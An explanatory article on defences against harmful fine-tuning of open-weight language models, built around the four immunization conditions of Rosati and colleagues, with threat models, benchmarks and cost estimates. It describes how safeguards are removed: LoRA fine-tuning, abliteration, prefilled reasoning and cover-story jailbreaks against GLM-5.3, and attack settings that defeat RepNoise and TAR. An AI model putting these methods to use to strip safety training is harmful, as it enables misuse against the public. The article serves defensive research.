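# What a defence against harmful fine-tuning must achieve when the developer does not control the fine-tuning

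## What control does a developer lose by releasing a model's weights?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The predictions depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on text. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, publishing the trained weights as a file that anyone can download, run and change.

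Developers usually build safeguards into a model before they release it. A safeguard is a property trained into a model to prevent harmful use. For example, developers may train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons or fraud, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Safeguards are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can undo them by training the model further. Harmful fine-tuning is further training meant to remove safeguards or add a harmful capability.

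*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) lists four conditions that a defence must meet when the developer does not control the fine-tuning: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability. It calls a model "immunized" if it has been altered before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails or requires more resources. The need for such a defence has become more pressing as open-weight models have improved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the leading proprietary ones. It also says that they decentralize power and enable safety research.

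### How training changes a model

Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is about 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and about 0.11 when it is 0.9. The loss on a dataset is the average over its tokens.

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry gives the direction and the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. In one training step, the software computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves the weights a little way against it:

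$$\theta[t+1] = \theta[t] - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta[t])$$

θ stands for the weights, t counts the steps, ℒ is the loss, ∇ℒ is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. The model barely learns if the learning rate is very low, and if it is very high, the steps overshoot and wreck abilities the model already had. Most training software refines this rule, for example by scaling each weight's move separately, but the principle is the same.

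Fine-tuning continues training from weights that are already trained, using a much smaller set of selected examples. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory because the software must store a gradient entry and some bookkeeping for each one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights, or matrices, and LoRA replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and BA is the add-on. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights, while an add-on of width 8 holds 65,536, or about 0.4 percent as many. A person with one rented graphics processor can therefore fine-tune models that they could not have trained from scratch.

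Refusal training is itself a form of fine-tuning. The developer collects harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them, or asks people to compare answers and trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Two analyses that Rosati and colleagues summarize suggest that this changes rather little inside the model. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning tends to put a thin wrapper around capabilities that survive underneath. Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a network that matter only for safe behaviour. Disabling as little as 1 percent of those safety-critical neurons was enough to restore compliance with harmful instructions, and freezing those neurons did not stop fine-tuning from removing the safeguards. On this evidence, a model that refuses to explain something often still contains the explanation, so an attacker only has to change how it responds.

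### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers and on a downloaded copy

Several companies let customers fine-tune a model without handing over its weights. The customer uploads examples, then uses the resulting model through the company's interface. Because the company runs the training, it can act at every stage. It can filter harmful examples out of the uploaded data, and it can change the training itself. Zhou and colleagues (2023) attach a removable set of weights that already fits harmful examples well, so the loss on those examples is low from the start, the gradient is small, and the main model learns little from them. The company can also repair the model after training. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) estimate how the weights shift when a model loses its safeguards, and use that estimate to shift them back. Once the customer starts using the model, the company can monitor that use. Hadley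 (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that the developer of a hosted model knows who its users are and what they do with it, and can change the model, limit access or take it offline.

Screening fine-tuning data is imperfect even on a company's own interface. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that attackers can use data that looks harmless to introduce harmful behaviour through OpenAI's interface.

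Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can no longer review the fine-tuning data, choose the training procedure, repair the resulting model, see the requests people send to it, or recall the file. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark of attacks on open-weight models, that any defence applied during or after fine-tuning assumes central control over the process. A developer who releases weights can therefore rely only on what it did to the model before publishing it.

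The developer also loses control over how people run the model, not just how they train it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from the AI company Anthropic, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI in simulated scenarios and got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. According to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, telling the model a cover story worked 64 percent of the time, writing the opening of its reasoning as though it had already agreed worked 92 percent of the time, and editing the weights worked every time. Anthropic's interface allows users to try only the cover story, which its Claude models refused in the tests. As Vonk notes, Anthropic sells closed models and gains from this comparison. Still, the gap is easy to explain, because a company can forbid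 certain inputs only on its own servers.

### The attacker that a defence has to stop

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can do and cannot do. Rosati and colleagues' threat model has become a common reference point for this problem. In it, the attacker wants to use a language model for harm or crime, such as phishing, that the model's safety training would otherwise prevent. The defender defines what counts as harm.

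To get there, the attacker assembles a dataset D_harmful of prompts X paired with the harmful responses Y that the model ought to give. The attacker then trains the model to produce those responses:

$$\underset{\theta[t]}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{harmful}}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta[t]}(X),\,Y\big), \qquad t \le T$$

M with the subscript θ[t] is the model after t training steps, M(X) is its output for the prompt X, and 𝔼 means the average over the dataset. The attacker starts from the released weights and looks for the weights that make the harmful responses most probable, taking at most T steps, which is the most the attacker has the resources for. The same formula describes ordinary, useful fine-tuning if D_harmful is replaced with, for example, a set of medical summaries. This is much of the reason it is hard to stop harmful fine-tuning while allowing useful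 fine-tuning.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, the attacker has full access to them, known as white-box access. The attacker can then change the model's architecture, the loss function and the way the model runs. The attacker also has enough harmful data to train on. The only real constraint is the attacker's budget of training steps, data, computing power and money, which Rosati and colleagues assume is too small to train a comparable model from scratch. They leave attackers who could afford that, and so would not need the released model, to policies that govern access to computing power.

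Harmful fine-tuning differs from two better-known attacks, backdoors and jailbreaks, in when it happens and what it changes. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training before release to plant a hidden trigger, such as a phrase, that switches on bad behaviour later. The attack depends on stealth, because it fails if the developer finds the trigger. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a finished model to answer a request it would normally refuse. It doesn't change the weights, so the user must repeat it in each conversation. Harmful fine-tuning happens after release and changes the weights permanently. It doesn't need stealth, because the attacker works on a private copy.

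The threat model covers supervised fine-tuning (training on fixed pairs of prompts and responses) but has two acknowledged gaps: reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for answers that score well, and direct editing of the weights. The second gap matters more today than it did in 2024 because one form of editing, abliteration, has become very popular. Abliteration finds the internal signal associated with refusing and suppresses it in the weights, without any training on harmful answers. A defence could meet every condition for fine-tuning and still fail against abliteration.

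### How little removal has taken

The first demonstrations that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards date from late 2023, and Rosati and colleagues collect them in a survey. Yang and colleagues removed the safeguards of eight models with supervised fine-tuning on only 100 question-and-answer pairs. Lermen and colleagues, and Gade and colleagues, trained only LoRA add-ons for Meta's Llama 2 models, which had gone through extensive safety training. Refusal rates dropped to nearly zero after less than $200 of training. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples of following instructions could also weaken the safeguards of a Llama 2 model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a developer cannot assume that only people with bad intentions will produce an unsafe copy.

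Those sums are for old models. For a recent and much larger one, Vonk reports that Anthropic spent about 2,200 hours of processor time, or roughly 4,400 dollars, editing the refusals out of GLM-5.3. The edited model refused between 2 and 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, where the original had refused over 90 percent, and it did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a team that had done the job before would spend about 1,200 dollars. Because this was weight editing, the figures don't directly measure the cost of fine-tuning the same model, but they give an idea of what an attacker currently has to spend when there is no defence.

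Many people outside the laboratory have removed the safeguards from released models. When Rosati and colleagues searched for "uncensored" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, on 19 February 2024, they found 267 results. By July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped of safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the later one covers several tags and methods of removal. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counts only abliterated models, whose safeguards were removed by editing the weights. It reports over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Both comparisons show real growth, though much of it comes from weight editing, which has become far easier. According to WYSU, abliterated models now outnumber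 those that lost their safeguards in other ways.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) traced what happens to models with their safeguards removed after someone uploads them. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found 3,471 original models of this kind and 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. The people who remove the safeguards are largely different from those who repackage the models. At least 1,055 producers made the originals, most of them publishing only one, while three accounts made 52 percent of the copies. One of those three accounts is no longer on Hugging Face, and neither are its 936 uploads, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies still circulate. The exact totals deserve some caution because a language model did the sorting and no human checked a sample.

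Because weights can be copied, someone has to pay to remove a safeguard only once. After that, a person with no skill and no budget can download the result. A defence that only makes removal too expensive for the average misuser therefore achieves little if one better-funded enthusiast removes the safeguard and publishes the modified weights.

It is harder to determine how all these altered models are used. People use them for fiction, role-play and security research as well as for crime. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that build on or recommend such models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A label such as "uncensored" also doesn't guarantee that a model will comply with unsafe requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 representative modified models on unsafe prompts. Unmodified models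 complied with 19.2 percent of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 74.1 percent, the latter figure as quoted by 10a Labs.

### Measuring harm after an attack

To tell whether a defence worked, a researcher must measure how harmful the model has become. Most studies either grade the model's answers to harmful questions or test whether it has hazardous knowledge.

BeaverTails, a common source of harmful questions, pairs questions on subjects such as criminal activity and animal abuse with answers, many of them unsafe. Attackers in experiments can train on some pairs and test on others. In a small demonstration, Rosati and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 (clearly harmless) to 5 (very harmful). Llama 2's 7-billion-weight chat model averaged 1.22 before any attack, and they took that score as their harmfulness threshold, φ, the highest score the defender will accept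 after an attack. They warn that nobody had properly validated the rating method. Their own results also show that a low score can mean either that the safeguards survived or that the model is broken. Under attack, their defended model ended up producing strings of disconnected words, and GPT-4 scored it at 1.22, the same as the original model.

StrongREJECT, the finer measure that Hossain and colleagues use, scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer is. These scores can overstate the danger, since heavy training may produce a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help anyone. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack only if the model loses no more than 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Even with that restriction, all 21 open-weight models they attacked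 scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack. The choice of measure makes some difference, since rises in StrongREJECT across their attacks correlated with rises in three other harm benchmarks at between 0.54 and 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are written to be close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. A model that knows nothing should score about 25 percent by guessing. Researchers use WMDP mainly to test defences that try to remove knowledge from a model or prevent the model from acquiring it. If the score rises again after fine-tuning, the model has relearned what the defender removed.

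Graded answers and knowledge tests can give opposite results. A model with flawless refusals may score very well on WMDP, because the multiple-choice questions are not requests for help with a weapon and the model has nothing to refuse. A model without the knowledge may still comply with a dangerous request and write something specific, convincing and wrong, which StrongREJECT can score highly because it does not check the facts. WMDP is also a limited proxy because recognizing the right option among four is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. A high score shows that the model has relevant knowledge, but not how much use an attacker could make of it.

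## What conditions must a defence meet to succeed?

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* sets four conditions a model must meet to count as immunized, using two measurements. The function f measures the harmfulness of a model's answers to a set of harmful prompts, and g measures the model's ability on harmless tasks. An asterisk marks the immunized model, so M\* with the subscript θ[0] is the immunized model as released, and M\* with the subscript θ[t] is the same model after t steps of training.

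In the published formulas, g stands for harmfulness instead of ability in one place, and the formula for trainability minimizes an ability score that it should maximize. The versions below correct these errors and use f for harmfulness throughout. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) restates the conditions with the two letters swapped. It also tests RepNoise, a defence that trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text resembles random noise. The results are useful here because the tests were designed around the four conditions.

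### Resistance

Resistance is the degree to which a defence prevents harmful fine-tuning. The defender first chooses the harmfulness threshold φ. Resistance is strong if no amount of harmful fine-tuning takes the model past it:

$$f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0$$

Weak resistance allows the model to become harmful eventually, but only after more training than the attacker can afford. Let t with the subscript φ be the smallest number of steps in which any attack gets the model past the threshold:

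$$t_\phi(M^*) = \min\{\,t : f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) > \phi\,\}$$

The defender tries to maximise the number of training steps the fastest attack needs, and the defence holds if that number is larger than T, the attacker's budget in steps. If the fastest attack needs 5,000 steps, the model is safe from an attacker with a budget of 1,000 steps but not from one with a budget of 10,000. A claim of weak resistance therefore means little unless the defender specifies a budget.

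The minimum number of training steps is taken over everything the attacker can vary, including the learning rate, batch size and data. An experiment can try only some combinations. If its fastest attack takes 5,000 steps, the true minimum is 5,000 or less, because an untried attack might be faster. Experiments can therefore prove that resistance is low but not that it is high. Rosati and colleagues expect that showing strong resistance will need a theoretical proof. They also suggest cryptographic methods that lock the weights against unauthorized changes. It is hard to see how a lock would help with an open-weight model, because anyone who can run the model must already have the weights in usable form.

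A model fails the resistance condition if it refuses harmful requests at release but complies after a short fine-tuning run, as models ordinarily do. More refusal training doesn't fix this. In the *Representation Noising* tests, a classifier scored answers from Llama 2's 7-billion-weight chat model, with higher scores for more harmful answers. The model scored 0.05 before any attack and 0.47 after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful samples. A copy first trained on refusals to 10,000 harmful questions scored 0.75 after the same attack.

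Whether a defence succeeds also depends on where the defender sets the threshold φ. Rosati and colleagues recommend the harmfulness of the original, safety-trained model before any attack. They also mention a looser standard, which requires only that the immunized model be less harmful after an attack than an undefended model after the same attack, but they don't consider this a real defence. After six attacks of different strengths, the RepNoise model had harmfulness scores between 0.08 and 0.13, while the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74. RepNoise therefore easily meets the looser standard. Under the recommended standard, φ is 0.05 and RepNoise fails all six times, though some of its scores are close enough to φ that a reasonable defender might accept them.

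### Stability

Stability requires the immunized model to do harmless tasks about as well as the original model did:

$$g(M^*_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx g(M_{\theta[0]}, D_{\text{ref}})$$

D_ref is a reference dataset, such as a set of standard test questions. Without this condition, a developer could protect a model by damaging it until it was useless. RepNoise does well here, keeping the immunized model's scores within 0.02 of the original's across seven standard tests, including general knowledge, common sense and ethics.

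Rosati and colleagues add that immunization should not make the model less safe in other ways, for example by making it easier to jailbreak or more biased. The formula includes this requirement only if the defender chooses reference tasks that measure it.

Both models in the formula are at step 0, so stability concerns only the model as released. It does not limit how the model's abilities change once an attacker starts training it.

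### Generalization

A defender needs harmful examples to build a defence, but will almost never have the same ones as the attacker. Let D_harm be the defender's harmful data and D′_harm the attacker's, with no examples in common. If the defender builds M\* using only D_harm, resistance must also hold when the attacker trains on D′_harm:

$$D_{\text{harm}} \cap D'_{\text{harm}} = \varnothing, \qquad f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D'_{\text{harm}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

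For strong resistance, the limit T disappears. The condition rules out defences that only block the particular examples the defender used.

Generalization is in-domain when both datasets cover the same kind of harm, for example when the defender and attacker use different samples of toxic text. It is cross-domain when the kinds of harm differ, for example when a defence built with toxic text has to withstand training on answers to harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues leave open how much cross-domain generalization is realistic to expect. As an intermediate test, they suggest leaving one category of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the defender's data and attacking with that category.

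RepNoise passed a test of this kind. *Representation Noising* reports harmfulness scores of 0.14 or less after attacks with five categories of BeaverTails questions that the defence had never used. After the same attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.40 and 0.81. But a defence built with harmful questions did not protect against training on toxic text, and an attack using HEx-PHI, a different collection of harmful questions, could also break it.

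The HEx-PHI result complicates the distinction between in-domain and out-of-domain attacks. Both collections consist of harmful questions, so the attack looks in-domain by subject, yet the difference between them was enough to defeat the defence. A claim of in-domain generalization is hard to interpret unless the defender also explains how similar the two datasets were. An attacker can collect data that looks quite different.

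### Trainability

Trainability requires that people can still fine-tune the immunized model for harmless tasks at about the usual cost. Let D_ok be a harmless dataset. After t₁ steps of training on it, the immunized model should do about as well as the original model does after t₂ steps, and the two numbers should be close:

$$\max_{\theta}\, g(M^*_{\theta[t_1]}, D_{\text{ok}}) \approx \max_{\theta}\, g(M_{\theta[t_2]}, D_{\text{ok}}), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon$$

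The tolerance ε is the number of extra steps the defender will accept. If the original model needs 300 steps to learn a task and ε is 30, the immunized model may take up to 330. Taken literally, the formula also rules out an immunized model that learns harmless tasks much faster than the original, although that would not be a problem. Requiring t₁ − t₂ ≤ ε would be enough.

The task must be one the model does badly at first, because otherwise there is no improvement to compare. *Representation Noising* uses tasks of turning text into structured data. On one of them, both the RepNoise model and the original improved from about 0.2 to 0.83 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

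Rosati and colleagues treat trainability, the ability to fine-tune a defended model for harmless purposes, as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected against harmful fine-tuning. They still want it because fine-tuning is so useful to businesses and researchers. A defence that blocked all training would give many people with harmless aims a reason to break it. If one of them unlocked an open-weight model and published the weights, anyone could use them, including people with harmful aims. A defence without trainability may therefore face more skilled opponents than one that allows harmless fine-tuning.

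The same concern influenced the name "immunization". Henderson and colleagues (2023) had earlier proposed "self-destructing models". Rosati and colleagues prefer "immunization" partly because some defenders want to keep harmless training possible, and partly because a defender may need the model to keep working after someone has tried to train it harmfully. However, none of the four conditions requires the model to still work after an attack, and their own experiment shows why this matters.

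### A small demonstration on Llama 2

To show how a researcher might measure the conditions, Rosati and colleagues immunized the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and then attacked it. They took 380 random BeaverTails questions with unsafe answers, 300 for training and 80 for testing. They set the threshold φ at 1.22, the original model's score.

For the defence, they had the original model write a refusal to each harmful question and read the results to check that they really were refusals. They then trained the model to minimize this loss:

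$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{refusal}}}\,\mathcal{L}(M_\theta(X),Y) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(X',Y')\sim D_{\text{harmful}}}\,\mathcal{L}(M_\theta(X'),Y')$$

The published formula has D_harmful in both terms, but the description makes clear that the first term uses the refusals. That term falls as refusals become more probable. The second term has a minus sign, so the total also falls as harmful answers become less probable. The constant λ, set to 0.1, weights the second term.

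The second term has no lower limit. If the probability of a harmful token drops from 0.1 to 0.001, its loss rises from about 2.3 to 6.9, and the total for that token falls by about 0.46. Training can keep lowering the total by making the model worse at predicting the words in harmful answers. Most of these are ordinary words that the model also needs for everything else. This may partly explain why the model turned out to be so fragile.

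The attack then trained the immunized model on harmful answers. One pass through the 300 samples, in batches of four, took 75 steps. At the end the score was 1.22, exactly the threshold, so the defence had held, judged by the score alone. The same attack made the original model harmful.

Before the attack, the immunized model politely refused to explain how to clog someone's toilet. After 25 steps it gave no answer, and after 50 and 75 it produced disconnected words. GPT-4 rated these answers harmless because they contained no usable advice. The attacker had failed to get a harmful assistant, but the model had also stopped giving coherent refusals.

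To test stability, the researchers measured the model's loss on 100 samples of ordinary English text similar to Llama 2's original training data. The loss was 3.87 before immunization, and they report that immunization preserved it. They consider this weak evidence, because a model can lose particular abilities and still predict ordinary text well.

The demonstration barely tested generalization, which requires the defence to work when the attacker's training data is different from the defender's. The 80 test questions were new to the model, but the defence and the attack seem to have used the same 300 training samples.

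The defence did not meet the trainability condition. The immunized model couldn't properly learn a harmless task, which was to turn sentences about video games into structured records of details such as each game's name, release year and genre. The original model scored only 0.1 on this task at first, so there was plenty of room to improve. The defence seems to have made the model hard to train on anything.

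The defence didn't meet the resistance condition either. Rosati and colleagues tried four learning rates for the attack, and the model became harmful at the highest, which was only 25 percent above the rate in the main experiment. An attacker would find that rate by trying a few settings. They conclude that they showed neither strong nor weak resistance and that this loss isn't good enough even as a baseline for later research. In the *Representation Noising* tests, a defence of the same type also failed at the main experiment's learning rate when the attack used 1,000 samples. It scored 0.77, slightly worse than the undefended model's 0.74.

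The demonstration therefore gives some evidence of stability but meets none of the other three conditions. It is mainly useful as a warning about f, because the formula for resistance does not distinguish a broken model from a safe one.

A high harmfulness score can also mislead. *Representation Noising* includes a control network that starts with random weights. After training on 10,000 harmful samples, the network scored between 0.82 and 0.86, higher than the attacked Llama 2 model. It had learned to imitate the style of harmful answers, but a model trained from scratch on so little text is unlikely to give anyone competent help.

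### Who decides what counts as harm

The defender decides what to include in D_harmful. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about harm and that a definition can protect some groups at the expense of others. *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, an essay on the broader research programme behind the conditions, treats choosing what to block as a fundamental alignment problem in its own right. It suggests starting with areas where agreement is easier, such as weapons development, fraud and illegal content.

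The mathematics applies equally to blocking harmless fine-tuning. Some immunization experiments treat recognizing car models or flowers as the "harmful" task because it is easy to measure. A company could use the same methods to stop customers from adapting a model to compete with its own products. A defence that meets the four conditions can block a kind of training, but the conditions don't establish whether the developer should block it.

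The recommended threshold has a similar weakness. If φ is the model's harmfulness before any attack, a developer whose model is more harmful to begin with gets an easier target. A model that averages 3 on the five-point scale would count as resistant if it stayed at 3, whereas one that averages 1.2 would have to stay at 1.2. An absolute limit would avoid this, but someone other than the developer might need to set it.

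The framework also assumes that the released model is already safe to use. The formula for resistance requires the immunized model's harmfulness to be at or below φ at step 0, before the attack begins. This isn't always true. *Representation Noising* was meant to include malicious computer code in its tests but left it out because the original models would already write it, so there was no safeguard to protect. In areas like this, a developer has to build a working safeguard first. Resistance also doesn't cover jailbreaks, which involve no training, so a strongly resistant model could still give dangerous answers to a cleverly worded prompt.

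### Are the conditions necessary, and are they enough?

A defence needs some form of resistance, but strong resistance isn't necessary, because the defence only has to outlast the attackers who might realistically try. Stability is necessary in practice, because even if a damaged model is perfectly secure, people will keep using the undamaged one or a competitor's.

Generalization is arguably part of resistance. If D_harmful is all the harmful data an attacker could collect, a model that resists training on D_harmful has already generalized. Listing generalization as a separate condition is still useful because defenders have only a sample of that data. Without an explicit requirement, they could test on the same sample they built the defence with and report success.

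Meeting all four conditions is not sufficient, because they cover only supervised fine-tuning and an attacker can use a different method. For example, Yi and colleagues (2024) removed safeguards with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another and which many developers use to make models safer.

The conditions also treat harmful and harmless training separately, although an attacker can do both. They do not require resistance to survive harmless fine-tuning. It survived in most of the *Representation Noising* tests, but after training on one harmless dataset, the RepNoise model scored 0.27 under an attack that had previously brought it to only 0.08. That is still far below the undefended model's 0.67, but it suggests that ordinary use could gradually weaken a defence. A fifth condition could require the model to stay resistant after any reasonable amount of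 harmless training.

Finally, under these conditions the defender chooses the harmfulness measure, the threshold and the budget. With this flexibility, two teams can both claim resistance but mean very different things. Hossain and colleagues found that studies of tamper resistance differ in their attacks, threat models and metrics, which makes it hard to tell which defences are promising.

### Other definitions of an immunized model

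Two other groups have defined immunization with three requirements each. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, give the more mathematical definition, for an attacker who keeps most of a model fixed and trains a simple linear layer on top of it. They measure the difficulty of training with the condition number κ, the ratio between the steepest and the gentlest curvature of the loss:

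$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

If κ is large, a learning rate low enough for the steepest direction makes very little progress along the gentlest one, so training is usually slow. Zheng and colleagues compare training that layer on top of the immunized model with training it directly on the input data. κ must be much larger on top of the model than on the input data for the harmful task, and no larger for the harmless task. The model is allowed to make harmless training faster. It must also still do its original task well.

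Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, set out requirements that are closer to Rosati and colleagues' and in some ways stricter. The first is primary utility, which means that the immunized model keeps the original's performance on its main task. Benign adaptability means that people can still adapt it well to unrelated harmless tasks, ideally as well as the original. Harmful inadaptability means that an attacker can't turn it into a useful harmful model with any feasible strategy:

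$$M_{\text{harm}} = \mathcal{A}^{\text{attk}}(M_{\text{immu}},\, D^{\text{attk}}_{\text{harm}}) \ \text{ performs poorly on the harmful task}$$

M_immu is the immunized model, and the attacker chooses both the dataset D and the whole procedure 𝒜. The attacker may also alter the released weights before training starts.

| | Rosati and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
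| Harmful training | Harmfulness stays at or below φ, always or within a budget | Much harder than training directly on the input data, as measured by κ | No feasible strategy gives a useful harmful model |
| Ordinary use | About as good as the original | About as good on the original task | About as good on the original task |
| Harmful data the defender hasn't seen | A separate condition | No requirement | Covered, because the attacker chooses the data |
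| Harmless training | Optional | Required | Required |

Li and colleagues' version has two advantages. It needs no separate condition for generalization, because the attacker picks the data from the start. The word "useful" also settles how to judge a broken model. The attacker has failed if an attack on the immunized Llama 2 model produces only gibberish, or if a random network learns to sound harmful without being able to help anyone.

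The version is less precise about cost. "Feasible" does the work of the attacker's budget, but it has no number attached. There is also no fixed threshold. In their experiments, Li and colleagues use a ratio from earlier work that compares the harmful performance U an attacker reaches from the original model and from the immunized one:

$$\frac{U(M_{\text{prim}}) - U(M_{\text{immu}})}{U(M_{\text{prim}})} \times 100$$

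If an attacker reaches 0.80 from the original model, M_prim, and 0.64 from the immunized model, the ratio is 20. This measure is close to the looser standard that Rosati and colleagues refused to call a defence, since the immunized model only has to end up less harmful than the undefended one. An attacker may be satisfied with 80 percent of the original performance. Even by this lenient measure, protection weakened substantially when the attack differed from the one the defender had prepared for.

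### Can one model meet all the conditions?

Resistance and trainability conflict because harmful and harmless fine-tuning differ only in the data. A defence has to make the model respond differently to the two kinds of data, which may be impossible if they are too similar. Zheng and colleagues show that, for the linear models they study, the outcome depends on the main directions in which each dataset varies. If the harmful and harmless data vary along exactly the same directions, in the same order of importance, no choice of weights can both maximize κ for the harmful task and minimize it for the harmless one. This doesn't prove that immunizing language models is impossible, because they are far more complicated and real datasets rarely match perfectly. But many dangerous tasks overlap with legitimate ones. For instance, training a model to explain how a virus spreads could help a vaccine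 researcher and a bioweapons developer in much the same way.

One response is to give up trainability. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, describe a defence that slows training on all data, harmful or not, while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. They count it as a success if the model collapses under attack. This avoids having to separate harmful data from harmless data, but it doesn't provide strong resistance. They prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defences by making the model larger, and that the resources this takes grow only linearly with the added size. Measuring resistance in training steps would miss these resources, because the attacker uses more memory and computing power per step instead of taking more steps.

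*Representation Noising* presents its defence, RepNoise, as meeting all four conditions, but also reports that attacks with higher learning rates and more data can defeat it, and that it doesn't generalize to other kinds of harmful data. In later tests by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, a different model with RepNoise relearned hazardous biology in about 30 to 40 steps at all but the lowest learning rate, compared with 10 to 30 for the unprotected model. RepNoise therefore meets the conditions against some attacks in its original tests, but not against everyone who might download the model.

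*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and more encouraging. It argues that a high condition number isn't enough to slow an attacker, because the loss can still fall quickly if the gradient on harmful data is large. Its method, BECON, raises the condition number and also flattens the loss around the released weights, so that each harmful training step achieves little. Nguyen, Le and colleagues report robust resistance to harmful fine-tuning under varied training settings, with general ability and harmless trainability largely intact. If these results hold up, resistance, stability and trainability are compatible at least against a limited set of attacks. Li and colleagues tested four other methods, so their negative findings don't settle whether BECON would withstand an attacker who uses settings its designers didn't try.

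## How costly must harmful fine-tuning become?

A defence with weak resistance works only against attackers who run out of resources before they succeed, so the developer has to decide which attackers the defence should stop. Papers on defences usually state the attacker's budget in training steps, because steps are easy to count. But attackers pay for computing time, data and labour, and the same number of steps can cost very different amounts.

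### What to count

The amount of text in one step depends on the batch size. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists several attacks from the original tests of TAR (tamper attack resistance), a defence that trains a model against simulated attackers. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps, but those with batches of 64 examples did twice as much training as those with batches of 32.

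Counting tokens solves this problem but ignores that larger models need more computation per token. Computing time accounts for both the number of tokens and the size of the model, as well as any changes an attack makes to the model's structure. For example, when Rosati and colleagues enlarged a model to undo their own 2026 defence, each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

The data and skill an attacker needs are harder to quantify. About 100 examples can be enough to make a model stop refusing, but an attacker who wants to restore missing knowledge needs text that contains it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider it unclear whether getting this data is much of an obstacle. It probably depends on the subject, since some dangerous knowledge is in published papers and some is not. Someone also has to choose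 the settings, fix the software when it crashes and recognize whether the attack worked. An attacker can hire someone with these skills or use published code, and AI coding agents can now do much of the work.

The budget should also include failed attempts. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the attacker can expect to pay

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

before succeeding. Suppose an attempt costs 20 dollars and works one time in five. The expected cost is then 100 dollars. A defence that stops 80 percent of attempts may look strong in a table of results, but it only makes the attack five times as expensive.

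The original tests of RepNoise always presented the training examples in the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, ran each attack five times, and found that trying different random orders could be enough to defeat both RepNoise and TAR. An average over the five runs would understate the danger, because an attacker can keep only the most harmful model.

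### From steps to dollars

A standard approximation gives the computing cost of fine-tuning:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{6\,N\,b\,t}{s}\,p_s$$

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, b is the number of tokens in a step, and t is the number of steps. The processor performs s operations per second and costs p_s dollars per second. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradient takes about four more. LoRA saves only about a third of these operations, because the calculation still has to pass through the frozen weights.

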